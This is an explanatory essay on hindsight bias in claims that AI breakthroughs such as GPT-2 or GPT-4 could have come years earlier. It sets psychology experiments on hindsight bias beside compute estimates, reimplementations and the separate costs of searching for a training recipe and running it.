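# Hindsight bias in claims that AI breakthroughs could have come earlier

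## The claim, the search behind an AI advance, and hindsight bias

People who write about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes argue that a breakthrough could have come years earlier. For example, they might say that a supercomputer of 2005 could have trained GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They usually divide the number of calculations needed to train the finished model by the speed of the older machine, and find that training would have taken weeks or months. Even if this arithmetic is right, the conclusion can be wrong, because nobody in 2005 had the finished model to copy. To find it, researchers would have had to try many unsuccessful designs on the same slow machine.

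People use such claims to work out what held AI back, and from that what will hold it back next. If good ideas were scarce, a handful of able researchers (or AI systems that do research) could make large advances on existing hardware, and restricting access to chips would do little to slow them. If computing power was scarce, progress should roughly follow the supply of chips, which is much easier to measure. Nobody can rerun the history of the field, so these forecasts depend heavily on judgements about what was possible in, say, 2005, and a systematic error in those judgements carries over into the forecasts. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied one such error, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it.

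### How researchers arrive at a model

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer sets them by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring how wrong the output is, and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the error. This process, from random starting values to a finished model, is called a training run. The amount of arithmetic in a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

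Before training starts, researchers have to choose the architecture, which determines what calculations the function performs and which feed into which. They also have to choose the data, the training procedure, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers or the size of each nudge during training. Together, these choices are called the recipe. To learn which parts of a recipe matter, researchers run ablations, in which they remove or replace one component, train again, and see how much worse the result gets.

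Arguments about what could have come earlier often involve two architectures, the recurrent network and the Transformer. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time and carries a running summary from each step to the next. The best-known kind, the long short-term memory network or LSTM (1997), has adjustable gates that control what the summary keeps and drops. The weakness of recurrent networks is that each step can't start until the previous one finishes. A Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, processes all the elements of a sequence together, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. It uses an operation called attention to compute how much each element should draw on every other.

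Researchers cannot work out the best recipe from theory alone, so they try things, and most of what they try does not make it into the final model.

### Run cost and search cost

Suppose a team builds a translation model on a machine that sustains 10^12 FLOP/s, and the final training run takes 10^18 FLOP. The run lasts a million seconds, or just under 12 days, which is the time needed to execute a known recipe once.

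To find that recipe, the team tried eight architectures with ten hyperparameter settings each, in trial runs a tenth the size of the final one. The 80 trials used 8 × 10^18 FLOP. Four full-size runs then used another 4 × 10^18 FLOP and produced worse systems than the one the team already had. In total, the search for the recipe, including everything the team tried and dropped, took 12 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 139 days on the same machine.

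If the project had started earlier, when the best machine such a team could get was ten times slower, the run would have taken 116 days, which is long but feasible for a determined lab. The search would have occupied the machine full-time for 1,389 days, nearly four years, with no guarantee at the outset that there was anything to find. An engineer who later reimplements the known recipe on the old machine needs only the 116-day run to report success.

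The factor of twelve is made up, and it would vary in practice. A team with a slow machine would run smaller trials and think more between them. On the other hand, someone had already narrowed the options to the eight architectures on the list, which also took work. An advance counts as idea-limited when the machines and data of the earlier date were sufficient for both the search and the run, and only the idea was missing. It counts as compute-limited when the search, the run or the demonstration of its benefit was out of reach on those machines.

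An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Hindsight bias*, applies the same reasoning to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. There had been warnings about the seals, but NASA didn't know which of its warnings would matter. It could have prevented the accident only by acting on every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost more than fixing the seals alone.

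### What the experiments found

Once people know the result of a search, they find it hard to see how uncertain the search was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a literature that by then had more than 800 papers, opens with a malpractice suit. A physician with a recent X-ray that clearly shows a tumour testifies that a colleague should have seen it on an earlier film, which looks normal to the unaided eye. Courts face the same difficulty when they decide whether a patented invention was obvious. Roese and Vohs distinguish bias from ordinary learning by timing. The later X-ray is the right evidence for treating the patient now, but not for judging what the first physician could have known. By that rule, an engineer building a model today should use everything learned about Transformers since 2017, while a historian judging a lab of 2005 should use none of it.

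Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted by a medical journal in 2003, reports the founding experiments. Baruch Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on an event that was probably unfamiliar to them, listed four possible outcomes, and asked for the probability of each. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, another described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two described patients in therapy. One group saw only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four groups read something false.

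Telling people that an outcome had happened raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons. In one, students who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while students told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The average rise across the comparisons was 10.8 percentage points. Only 2.1% called the reported outcome certain. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more the report raised its estimated odds.

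One could defend these students, because an outcome is evidence. Somebody who hears that the British won may reasonably conclude that they were stronger than the passage suggested. Fischhoff concedes this, and adds that nobody can name the correct probability for a war that happened once. In his two further experiments, he avoided the problem by asking questions that had a correct answer. In Experiment 2, students who had read an outcome had to respond as they would have without it. In Experiment 3, they had to respond as other students had who did not know the outcome.

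| Experiment | What students who knew the outcome had to estimate | Cases in which they rated it higher than students who did not know | Average rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How likely the outcome was | 24 of 24 | 10.8 |
| 2 | What they would have said without knowing it | 13 of 16 | 9.2 |
| 3 | What other students, who did not know it, had said | 14 of 16 | 8.7 |

Trying to set aside knowledge of the outcome helped only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance. Experiment 3 is the experiment relevant to AI history, because a claim about what a lab could have done in 2005 is a claim about what other people could see without knowing the outcome.

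Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students who were not told an outcome gave an average rating of 4.28 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. In the later experiments, students believed that they or others would have seen this relevance in advance. Similarly, to a historian who knows that attention became the core of the leading language models, early papers with something like attention look like signals among the noise of the many papers from the same years that led nowhere. Fischhoff compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where one could have got lost.

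Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) ran three experiments on how predictable people find research results. All participants read how a study worked. Some were also told what it had found, while the rest considered that result as a hypothetical. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), people who knew the result called it less surprising and thought it more likely to replicate. Slovic and Fischhoff worried that observers who find a result predictable might conclude that the study was unnecessary. Similarly, someone who finds the Transformer obvious might conclude that the years of work before it were a delay.

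### Three levels, and the pull of a good story

Roese and Vohs divide the bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement, as when a researcher recalls having always backed neural networks but old emails show doubt. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have seen it coming. They order the levels with foreseeability at the top, but say the experimental evidence for separating them is still sparse. Claims that an advance could have come earlier seldom involve memory, since most people who make them were not there. They draw on the other two levels. In hindsight the path from idea to working model looks straight, so it seems that a competent person would have foreseen the result from the start.

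Roese and Vohs argue that the better people can explain an outcome, the more inevitable it seems in hindsight. Imagining a different outcome, or counterfactual, tends to weaken this bias, but a counterfactual with a satisfying cause ("if she had trained harder, she would have won") tends to strengthen it. "If somebody had thought of the Transformer in 2005, we would have had it in 2005" is a counterfactual of the second kind. It sounds like open-minded speculation, but it focuses attention on the missing idea, when a lack of machines, data, software or trial runs might have been enough on its own to stop the project.

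### How large the bias is, and whether it replicates

The usual measure of hindsight bias is *d*, the gap between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a mean *d* of 0.39. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the average estimate from people who know the outcome is higher than about 65% of the estimates from people who do not. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. For groups of equal size, that converts to a *d* of about 0.35, fairly close to the later result. They also warned that studies built on almanac questions can produce unusually large effects.

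Replications of the classic hindsight bias experiments have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) reran Fischhoff's Experiment 2 with 890 people and found the bias. They also reran Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 people, for which FORRT's atlas of replications lists a mean *d* of 0.40. But in *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered replication of Experiment 2 with 431 Brazilians, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no difference between judgements in hindsight and in foresight. Their pooled *d* across all comparisons was 0.12, with a confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.37. The FORRT entry on Fischhoff's 1975 paper lists one successful replication and two failures.

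The laboratory effect is probably real but modest, and less reliable than its reputation. An average shift of ten points does not refute anyone's claim about 2005. There is reason to think the shift is larger in AI history, though nobody seems to have measured it there. Fischhoff's uninformed students only had to divide 100% among four listed outcomes, which is easier than what a researcher in 2005 faced, with no list that included the Transformer.

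Expertise, including in machine learning, may not protect people from hindsight bias. The 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among people familiar with the task, but the 2004 meta-analysis, which Roese and Vohs say defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

### What reduces it

Telling people about the bias does little. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a report on historical judgement written for the US Department of Defense, recommends two other things: arguing against the inevitability of what happened, and going back to records that people made before they knew the outcome. It cites Douglas Freeman, the biographer of Robert E. Lee, who tried not to know about later events while he worked on any given period. (The report notes drily that this asks a lot when everyone knows who surrendered at Appomattox.)

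Arguing for a different outcome has better experimental support. Slovic and Fischhoff had people explain how a study could have come out the opposite way, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis after learning the correct one also showed less bias, but still some. Munnich and colleagues found very little hindsight bias in two experiments with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. They suspect that their procedure removed it, since every participant had to explain an alternative result before rating how surprising the actual one was, but their data cannot rule out that the effect was simply weak. Similarly, in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found that people who had given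 a hindsight estimate lowered their probabilities when they were then instructed to judge in foresight.

Roese and Vohs advise limiting this remedy to two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible, and become more convinced that things had to go as they did. For an AI advance, this means naming two or three concrete ways an earlier project could have failed, such as using a data set too small to show any gain, or everyone stopping after a first trial with bad settings.

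### Three errors that resemble it

Outcome bias is judging how good a decision was by how it turned out. For example, a lab might spend its whole budget on one large training run that has an even chance of failing, and the run might succeed. Commentators who praise the lab's judgement because of that success show outcome bias, even if they accept that the odds were even and so show no hindsight bias.

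The curse of knowledge is the difficulty informed people have in imagining what less informed people don't know. Unlike hindsight bias, it doesn't require knowing an outcome. An engineer who writes down the Transformer recipe for an imaginary colleague in 2005 will leave out steps that practitioners now take without thinking, such as scaling the random starting values of the parameters, and will sincerely believe the instructions are complete.

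Survivorship bias comes from an incomplete sample. Somebody who counts the experiments in the published papers behind today's successful models, and treats the total as the amount of search required, leaves out the experiments that were dropped. The historian R. H. Tawney, whom both Fischhoff and *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* quote, complained that historians make an existing order look inevitable by pushing the losing forces into the background. Someone judging an AI claim can be free of hindsight bias and still make this mistake, because the dropped experiments often left no record.

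Judging whether an AI advance could have come earlier therefore takes five steps. The first is to state the claim exactly. The second is to remove from the recipe whatever people learned only later. The third is to estimate the resources the search required. The fourth is to decide which failed branches to count, where a failed branch is a line of experiments that researchers pursued but that did not enter the final recipe. The fifth is to check whether an experiment within reach at the time would have shown that the idea worked.

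## Say what "feasible earlier" means

The claim that GPT-2 was feasible in 2005 can mean any of three things. One is that someone given the finished recipe could have run it on a 2005 machine. Another is that someone could have found the recipe from what people knew in 2005. The strongest is that someone could have found it and also had a good enough reason to look.

Each of these claims contains the one before it. A search ends with a successful run, so whoever can afford the search can afford the run, but not the other way round. And a search that was affordable in principle does not explain why history went as it did. For that, one needs a person or an organisation with the money, and evidence at the time that would have justified spending it. (A reason to try is not worth much on its own, since people often have good reasons to try things that are far beyond their machines.)

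A run calculation is therefore much better at refuting such claims than at supporting them. If training GPT-2 would have taken a thousand years on the fastest machine of 2005, the claim that it was feasible then is wrong, however easy the search would have been. A result of six weeks would still leave open harder questions, such as whether the search was feasible.

### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

The GPT-2 calculation comes from the pseudonymous blogger dynomight. From 2004 to 2008 the fastest computer in the world was BlueGene/L, which IBM built for $290 million at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons lab. By November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much arithmetic training GPT-2 took, so dynomight collected four estimates, which range from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and settled on 10^21. At BlueGene/L's speed, that would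 take about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

This assumes the machine works at its benchmark speed throughout. The benchmark is solving a large set of linear equations, which suits supercomputers well. In neural network training, processors spend more time waiting for memory and each other. If BlueGene/L had sustained 30% of its benchmark speed, the run would have taken 138 days, but the 30% is a guess.

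| Estimate of GPT-2's training compute | FLOP | Days at full speed | Days at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, assuming one pass over the data | 1.9 × 10^20 | 8 | 26 |
| Two days on 256 Google chips, an unsourced claim | 8 × 10^20 | 33 | 110 |
| Round figure | 10^21 | 41 | 138 |
| Highest | 2.5 × 10^21 | 103 | 344 |

The run time also depends on the exact date. When IBM first built BlueGene/L, it ran at a quarter of its November 2005 speed, and at 30% of that, the round figure gives a run of a year and a half. Still, a determined lab could have managed even the slowest of these runs, so the arithmetic is consistent with the claim that somebody could have run the recipe on BlueGene/L.

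A training run also needs memory and software. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take up 6 gigabytes, and each of BlueGene/L's 65,536 nodes had half a gigabyte of memory. Programmers would have had to split the model over at least a dozen nodes, using software that did not exist then, and the 30% depends on how well they could have done this.

A reader of the post doubted that anyone in 2005 could have collected GPT-2's training text, which was 40 gigabytes from over 8 million documents. OpenAI gathered it by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. That method was not available, because Reddit started only in June 2005, but the text itself was. In 2006 Google released statistics on word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages, more than a hundred times what GPT-2 used. So in 2005 Google had plenty of text and Livermore had the machine, and whether "the data existed" depends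 on who would have done the training.

If BlueGene/L had a useful life of four years, a 138-day run would have used about 9% of it, or some $27 million of the purchase price, before electricity and staff. In 2019 the run cost about $50,000, according to StartledWatermelon, a Reddit commenter discussing a cheap retraining of GPT-2 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A lab could have justified $50,000 as an experiment, but probably no one in 2005 would have paid 500 times as much for a program that writes plausible paragraphs.

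In the same comment, StartledWatermelon wrote that Karpathy had reproduced the model but not the research effort behind it. StartledWatermelon added that in 2019 people may not even have known good values for basic settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the parameters. furrypony2718, who had posted the news, agreed that the rerun showed what a technology eventually costs rather than what it costs to develop.

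### GPT-4 on graphics cards from 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier systems. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games. The research group Epoch AI used a simulator of large training runs to estimate how large a model somebody could have trained on such cards in three months with an unlimited budget. The result was 10^26 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

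Training GPT-4 on GTX 580s would have taken about 16 million cards. Eight million would have been enough if each card ran at its peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but the simulator doubles that number because the cards can't run at full speed while they exchange data. At $300 each, the cards alone would have cost about $5 billion, compared with about $400 million for the GPUs OpenAI used.

Epoch AI says it ignored cost on purpose, to show what the simulator can do, and it marks several inputs as guesses, including the network delays and the share of its rated speed that a card reaches in practice. Its estimate also leaves out servers, buildings, cables, electricity and training text. Nvidia rated the card at 244 watts, so 16 million of them would draw about 4 gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. By the usual rule for balancing model size against data, a run of 10^26 FLOP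 needs about 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), over a thousand times as many as GPT-2's data set contained.

The largest omission is again the recipe. In 2012 the Transformer was five years away, so a lab with 16 million cards would not have known what to run on them. Its first failed full-size run would have tied up a $5 billion machine for three months.

Epoch AI concluded that the technology of 2012 was enough to train a model "as big as GPT-4". The news site The Decoder reported this under the headline *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs*, which changes a claim about a model's size into a claim about GPT-4 itself. The article does give the price, though, which it puts at about ten times that of modern hardware.

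### Sending back the recipe or the hardware

From 2008 onwards the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how advanced AI would arrive. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post, checks whose predictions held up. Hanson held that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more, and guessed that a desktop computer of 2008, or maybe even of 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Nobody has found an algorithm that does this, so even the claim about running such a mind can't be checked. The post sides with Hanson on this point, mainly because of AlexNet, which used known methods in a much bigger network by running it on GPUs.

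A commenter disagreed and proposed two thought experiments. In one, somebody sends many of today's AI chips back to 2008, with everything needed to run them but no instructions. In the other, somebody sends back the Transformer paper and some documentation, but no chips. The commenter thought the people with the paper would get "pretty far, pretty quickly", building more hardware if necessary once they knew what it was for. With the recipe for a small working GPT, they might need less than a year. The people with the chips would still need many years to reach GPT-3, because designing experiments, programming them and analysing the results takes longer than running them. The post's author still thought hardware had mattered more, but admitted to preferring the paper in that situation.

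These experiments help explain the labels. If the recipe alone would have brought an advance forward by most of the available years, that suggests the advance was idea-limited, and if the hardware alone would have done so, that suggests it was compute-limited.

However, the experiment gives the people of 2008 the results of the search for the recipe, and an advance is idea-limited only if their own machines could have done that search. So a successful recipe-back experiment shows that the run was feasible, but not whether the advance was idea-limited. Another commenter on the post raised the related point that it is unclear how many of the algorithmic improvements depended on cheap computing for experiments. A fairer version of the experiment would send back one sentence, such as "build the whole network out of attention", and leave the people of 2008 to find the settings.

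Often, having either the recipe or the hardware earlier would have helped. Suppose an advance came nine years after 2008, but would have taken only two years if researchers had been given the recipe in 2008, or five if they had been given the hardware instead. The recipe would have saved seven years and the hardware four, so the advance was more idea-limited than compute-limited, and it is better to give these rough numbers as well as the label. More hardware also helps researchers find ideas, because a team that can run a hundred trials a week learns faster than one that can run two.

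Someone has run the recipe-back experiment in chess. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2020 the LessWrong post *Measuring hardware overhang* estimated that Stockfish, a leading modern chess program, would match Deep Blue while running on a 100 MHz home PC from 1994. The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, estimates that Stockfish would be far stronger than Kasparov on a typical 1997 PC, and that better software gave about the same gain as ten years of hardware progress. Programs that use neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines, so the result depends on which modern recipe one sends back.

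Finding better ideas for chess programs in the 1990s depended partly on computing power. Stockfish's developers decide which changes to keep by playing thousands of games per change on volunteers' computers, which a programmer in 1994 could not have done. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* later tested the reverse case, an old program on a new computer, after the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked for it. That test is easier to do than the hardware-back thought experiment, but it measures something else, because programmers who had a fast machine at the time would have used it to improve the program.

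### What it is worth to know that something works

Nobody trained GPT-2 in 2005 because nobody had invented it. In a post, dynomight asks why not and answers with a story about Rome. The Romans never explored the Atlantic because, as far as they knew, there was nothing in it. But suppose that when they destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, they had found a chest of gold labeled as coming from Gold Island, somewhere in the middle of the Atlantic. They would probably have worked out how to build better ships.

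In the AI version, a civilisation collapses and, a thousand years later, gets back to the technology of 2005. People have forgotten everything about language models except that 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a statistical model on huge amounts of text, and that such a model is useful for generating text. dynomight thinks they would build one sooner than we did, but calls this debatable.

In 2000, researchers did not know how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be. When the US decided in 1961 to go to the moon, it knew the physics and was sure it wanted to get there, so it could commit huge sums in advance. Language modelling instead moved in small steps. Cheaper computing allowed more experiments, and promising results attracted people and money for further experiments.

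I find this convincing as an account of motive.

A funder who knows that success is possible will keep paying after failures that would otherwise end the project. The imaginary translation team, with its 80 trials, might reasonably have given up after its fourth failed full-size run, but it would have started a fifth if it had known that a good recipe existed.

But the sentence that the survivors remember includes much more than the fact that computers can write useful text. It also gives the type of method (statistical models), the data (text) and the amount of compute (10^21 FLOP). The amount of compute may be the most valuable part. If they use 10^17 FLOP and get gibberish, they know that they need ten thousand times more. A researcher in 2005 who got the same gibberish would have concluded that the method was bad. Without those details, the survivors would know only that computers will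 one day write useful text, which plenty of people in 2005 already believed.

They could not tell from that belief where to look. In 2008 Hanson thought highly of Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world into a database by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky gave Cyc almost no chance of success, and today's language models do not rely on it. A funder in 2005 with vague instructions could well have spent the money on Cyc.

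Chess allows a rough test. After 1997 every chess programmer knew that a computer could beat the world champion. A 1994 PC would have been fast enough with the right program, but no PC program beat a reigning champion in a match until 2006. Programmers knew that a supercomputer could win, but not how little hardware was needed. The evidence is weak, since they may also have lost some motivation once Kasparov had been beaten.

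dynomight draws a conclusion about secrecy: demonstrating a new AI system helps competitors more than the details of how it works, because a demonstration tells them that investment will pay off. This is plausible for today's labs, which already share most of the recipe and have the machines. It is less plausible for a lab of 2005, which would have had to find nearly everything else as well.

### Signs of a badly stated claim

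Many claims that AI could have come earlier leave out the date, the budget or the people who would have done the work, so nobody can check them. In 2025 Windows Central reported on a 26-year-old Dell PC that ran a version of Llama, Meta's language model, under Windows 98. The investor Marc Andreessen commented that old PCs "could literally have been smart all this time" and that people could have been talking to their computers for 30 years. He did not say who would have trained the model in the 1990s, on what machine or with what text. Running a trained model on an old PC shows even less than the BlueGene/L calculation, because training takes vastly more arithmetic than generating a reply.

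Another sign is a mid-argument shift from "could have run" to "could have invented". On the forum Hacker News, rahen began by noting that a model with 300,000 parameters runs on a Pentium II, a PC processor from 1997. By the end of the same comment, rahen had concluded that "we weren't held back by hardware, we were held back by ideas", and a later comment added that AI could have advanced decades faster.

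Another user, alganet, asked how anyone would have trained the model in 1997, and estimated that it would have taken 100 gigabytes of memory. The question was the right one, but the estimate is far too high, because 300,000 parameters take up about 1.2 megabytes and training needs only a modest multiple of that. rahen replied that the limiting factor was "the conceptual framing as well as the datasets". This changes the claim, because an advance that lacked data was not limited by ideas alone. alganet then quoted the paper that introduced LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s that reads handwritten digits. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" says that in 1989 a network that complex would have needed several weeks of training and more data than was available, so nobody considered it.

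A checkable claim about GPT-2 is that in November 2005 Lawrence Livermore, with the full recipe, working software and 40 gigabytes of Google's web text, could have trained it on BlueGene/L in one month to one year. This is probably true. The estimate would not apply if the lab had started from the research papers of the time instead of the full recipe, because it includes no time for finding the recipe.

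## List what a modern reimplementation borrows from later knowledge

Livermore could probably have run GPT-2 in 2005 if someone had given it the full recipe. But anyone who reruns an old result today makes most of the choices in its recipe out of habit, without noticing that somebody had to discover them. So the second step is to list these choices, date each one, and see which came after the date in the claim.

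### Ten items and their dates

Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* describes a training run from January 2026 that matched GPT-2's performance for $73, and lists what went into it. The table gives one example for each kind of choice, mostly from that run. A tokeniser cuts text into tokens. An optimiser is the rule for changing each parameter based on the measured error.

| Item | Typical choice today | Published |
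|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Rotary position encoding, which marks a token's place by rotating its vector | 2021 |
| Initialisation | Random starting values scaled to the size of each layer | 2010, with a version in 1989 |
| Optimiser | Muon | 2024 |
| Learning-rate schedule | A short warm-up, then a slow decline | 2017 |
| Data mix | FineWeb-Edu, web pages that a classifier picked for educational value | 2024 |
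| Tokeniser | Byte-pair encoding | 1994 for compressing files, 2015 for translation |
| Model-to-data ratio | About 20 tokens per parameter | 2022 |
| Target score | CORE, an average over 22 tests | 2024 |
| Software | FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention on GPUs | 2022 |
| The fact that it works | A model with 1.5 billion parameters writes coherent text | 2019 |

Six of the ten are newer than GPT-2, so OpenAI could not have trained the model for anywhere near $73 in 2019, even at today's chip prices.

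Some items have more than one possible date. Philip Gage published byte-pair encoding in 1994 as a way to compress files. In 2015 Rico Sennrich and colleagues used it to let a translation system spell out rare words, and language model developers later adopted it. For a claim about 2005, the 1994 date is too generous, because a reader of Gage's article had no reason to connect it with language modelling. It is fairer to use the date when someone first showed the method working on a similar problem. Testing the claim against the earlier date is still worthwhile, because if the verdict is the same under both, the choice of date doesn't matter.

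If an item appeared after the claimed date, someone doing a rerun can replace it with the best alternative published by that date, or keep it and add the work of discovering it to the search. Neither option works for the last row, because they can't forget that the result is possible.

The list will also have gaps, because written descriptions omit a lot of what makes a method work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave AI agents the training script behind one speed record for a GPT-2-sized model and tested whether they could reproduce the improvement that led to the next record. The agents of that time struggled even with detailed hints, such as pseudocode or a paper-style description.

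### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues published a neural network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt it, first as faithfully as he could and then with modern methods, which he called "cheating with time travel". The network has 9,760 parameters. The original training run made 23 passes over 7,291 small grayscale images and took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's copy took 90 seconds on a laptop.

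Karpathy's faithful copy differed from the original even before he tried to improve it. LeCun's images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST, a larger collection from the 1990s. The formula for the starting values looked garbled in the scan, and the paper's description left out how two of the layers connect, so he guessed both. He also used a simpler optimiser. This copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989.

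Karpathy then made four cumulative changes. He does not date them, so the years below are when researchers introduced or popularized each method.

| Version | Errors on test digits | Knowledge it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00% | 1989 |
| Karpathy's copy | 4.09% | 1989, plus guesses and newer images |
| Cross-entropy loss, which scores the probability given to the correct digit | 4.38% | Late 1980s |
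| AdamW optimiser, with a falling learning rate | 3.59% | 2017 (its parent, Adam, 2014) |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel, 60 passes | 2.19% | 1990s |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and ReLU units, 80 passes | 1.59% | 2012 (ReLU was popular from about 2010) |

Altogether, the changes made the error rate 61% lower than the copy's and 68% lower than the original's. The final version needs 80 passes, which would have taken ten to twelve days on the Sun workstation. The recipe-back experiment succeeded because LeCun's group could have run this version.

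The combination of changes would have been harder to find in 1989 because some of them don't help on their own. Cross-entropy added five errors on the test set, which is well within chance, and Karpathy kept it because he knew it was standard. He also found that neither ReLU nor extra training passes alone gave a substantial gain in the original network. A researcher in 1989 who tested one change at a time, at three days or more per trial, would have had good reason to drop all three.

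AdamW also saved Karpathy some tuning. He says a finely tuned older optimiser can work very well, but Adam is a strong baseline with little or no tuning. He set AdamW's learning rate to 0.0003, a value practitioners often use. In 1989 someone would have had to find good settings by trial and error.

The pixel shifts are the best candidate for an idea that was missing. They came with the largest drop in error, 1.4 of the 2.5 percentage points, and they need no mathematics or hardware that LeCun's group lacked. LeCun trained on distorted copies of digits in the 1990s.

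Other modern ideas did not help at this size. Karpathy built a tiny Vision Transformer, which applies the Transformer to images, with about as many parameters and as much arithmetic as LeCun's 1989 network, but it could not match that network's performance. He notes that several later inventions, such as residual connections (shortcuts that let a layer's input skip past it), matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have got stuck without a bigger computer.

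### Knowledge and data

Karpathy also tried about seven times as many training images, with and without the modern changes.

| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 recipe | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| 2022 recipe | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Later knowledge removed 61% of the errors with the small data set and 54% with the large one. Moving from the small data set to the large one removed 33% of the errors under the old recipe, but only 21% under the new one. The two gains overlap, partly because shifting an image by a pixel effectively creates more data. Anyone estimating how much of an improvement came from later knowledge therefore has to specify which data set they held fixed.

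More data also required more computing. The 1989 recipe ran for 100 passes over 50,000 images, or 5 million image presentations, compared with 168,000 in the original. That would have taken about 89 days at the Sun's speed. Someone would also have had to label the extra images. So the 2.74% in the table would have been much harder for LeCun to achieve than the 1.59%, although it uses only his recipe.

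### What made GPT-2 cheap

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 has fallen so far that the original looks wasteful, but comparing prices for models of different sizes exaggerates the fall. In June 2024 the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *GPT-2 five years later* that training a GPT-2-class model cost around $20 (Willison, 2024). The price fits a run he had described six days before, in which Karpathy's code trained a GPT-2 model in 90 minutes on eight A100 GPUs (Willison, 2024). That was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, while the $43,000 that Karpathy gives for 2019 paid for the largest, with 1.5 billion.

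*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compares the large model's original cost of about $50,000 with the $672 cost of Karpathy's 2024 rerun. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a factor of 10 of that 74-fold drop, while better training text and better use of it account for another factor of 3. OpenAI seems to have trained on the same 10 billion tokens about ten times, while Karpathy used fewer than 30 billion tokens of better text. The remaining factor of a bit over 2 comes from software that keeps the chips busier.

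The hardware factor is probably too high. Gundlach used Nvidia's figure of 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s for an H100 GPU, a speed the chip reaches at the usual 16-bit precision only if it can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Ordinary training gets at most half that speed. With the lower figure, hardware explains a factor of about 5.5 and the remainder grows to about 4.5. Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes could each be off by a factor of four anyway.

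| Period | Cost of matching the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 | Total fall | Hardware | Text and its use | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | $50,000 to $672 | 74× | 5.5× to 11× | 3× | 2.3× to 4.5× |
| 2024 to 2026 | $672 to $73 | 9× | 1.15×, from lower rental prices | Not separated | 8×, including text |

The chips stayed the same between 2024 and 2026, so nearly all of the fall in cost over that period came from changes in the recipe, text and software, though some could come from a change in the tests used as the target. Over the full seven years, the cost fell by a factor of about 600, of which hardware contributed a factor of roughly 6 to 13. At 2019 prices, the 2026 recipe would have cost something like $450 to $950 if programmers had got the older chips to work as efficiently. The original run cost $43,000, about 45 to 95 times as much.

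Hardware and software are hard to separate, though. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that as chips get faster, programmers have to do a lot of work to keep them as busy as before. If programmers succeed, the share of peak speed that a company reaches stays level, and their work shows up in the statistics as better hardware.

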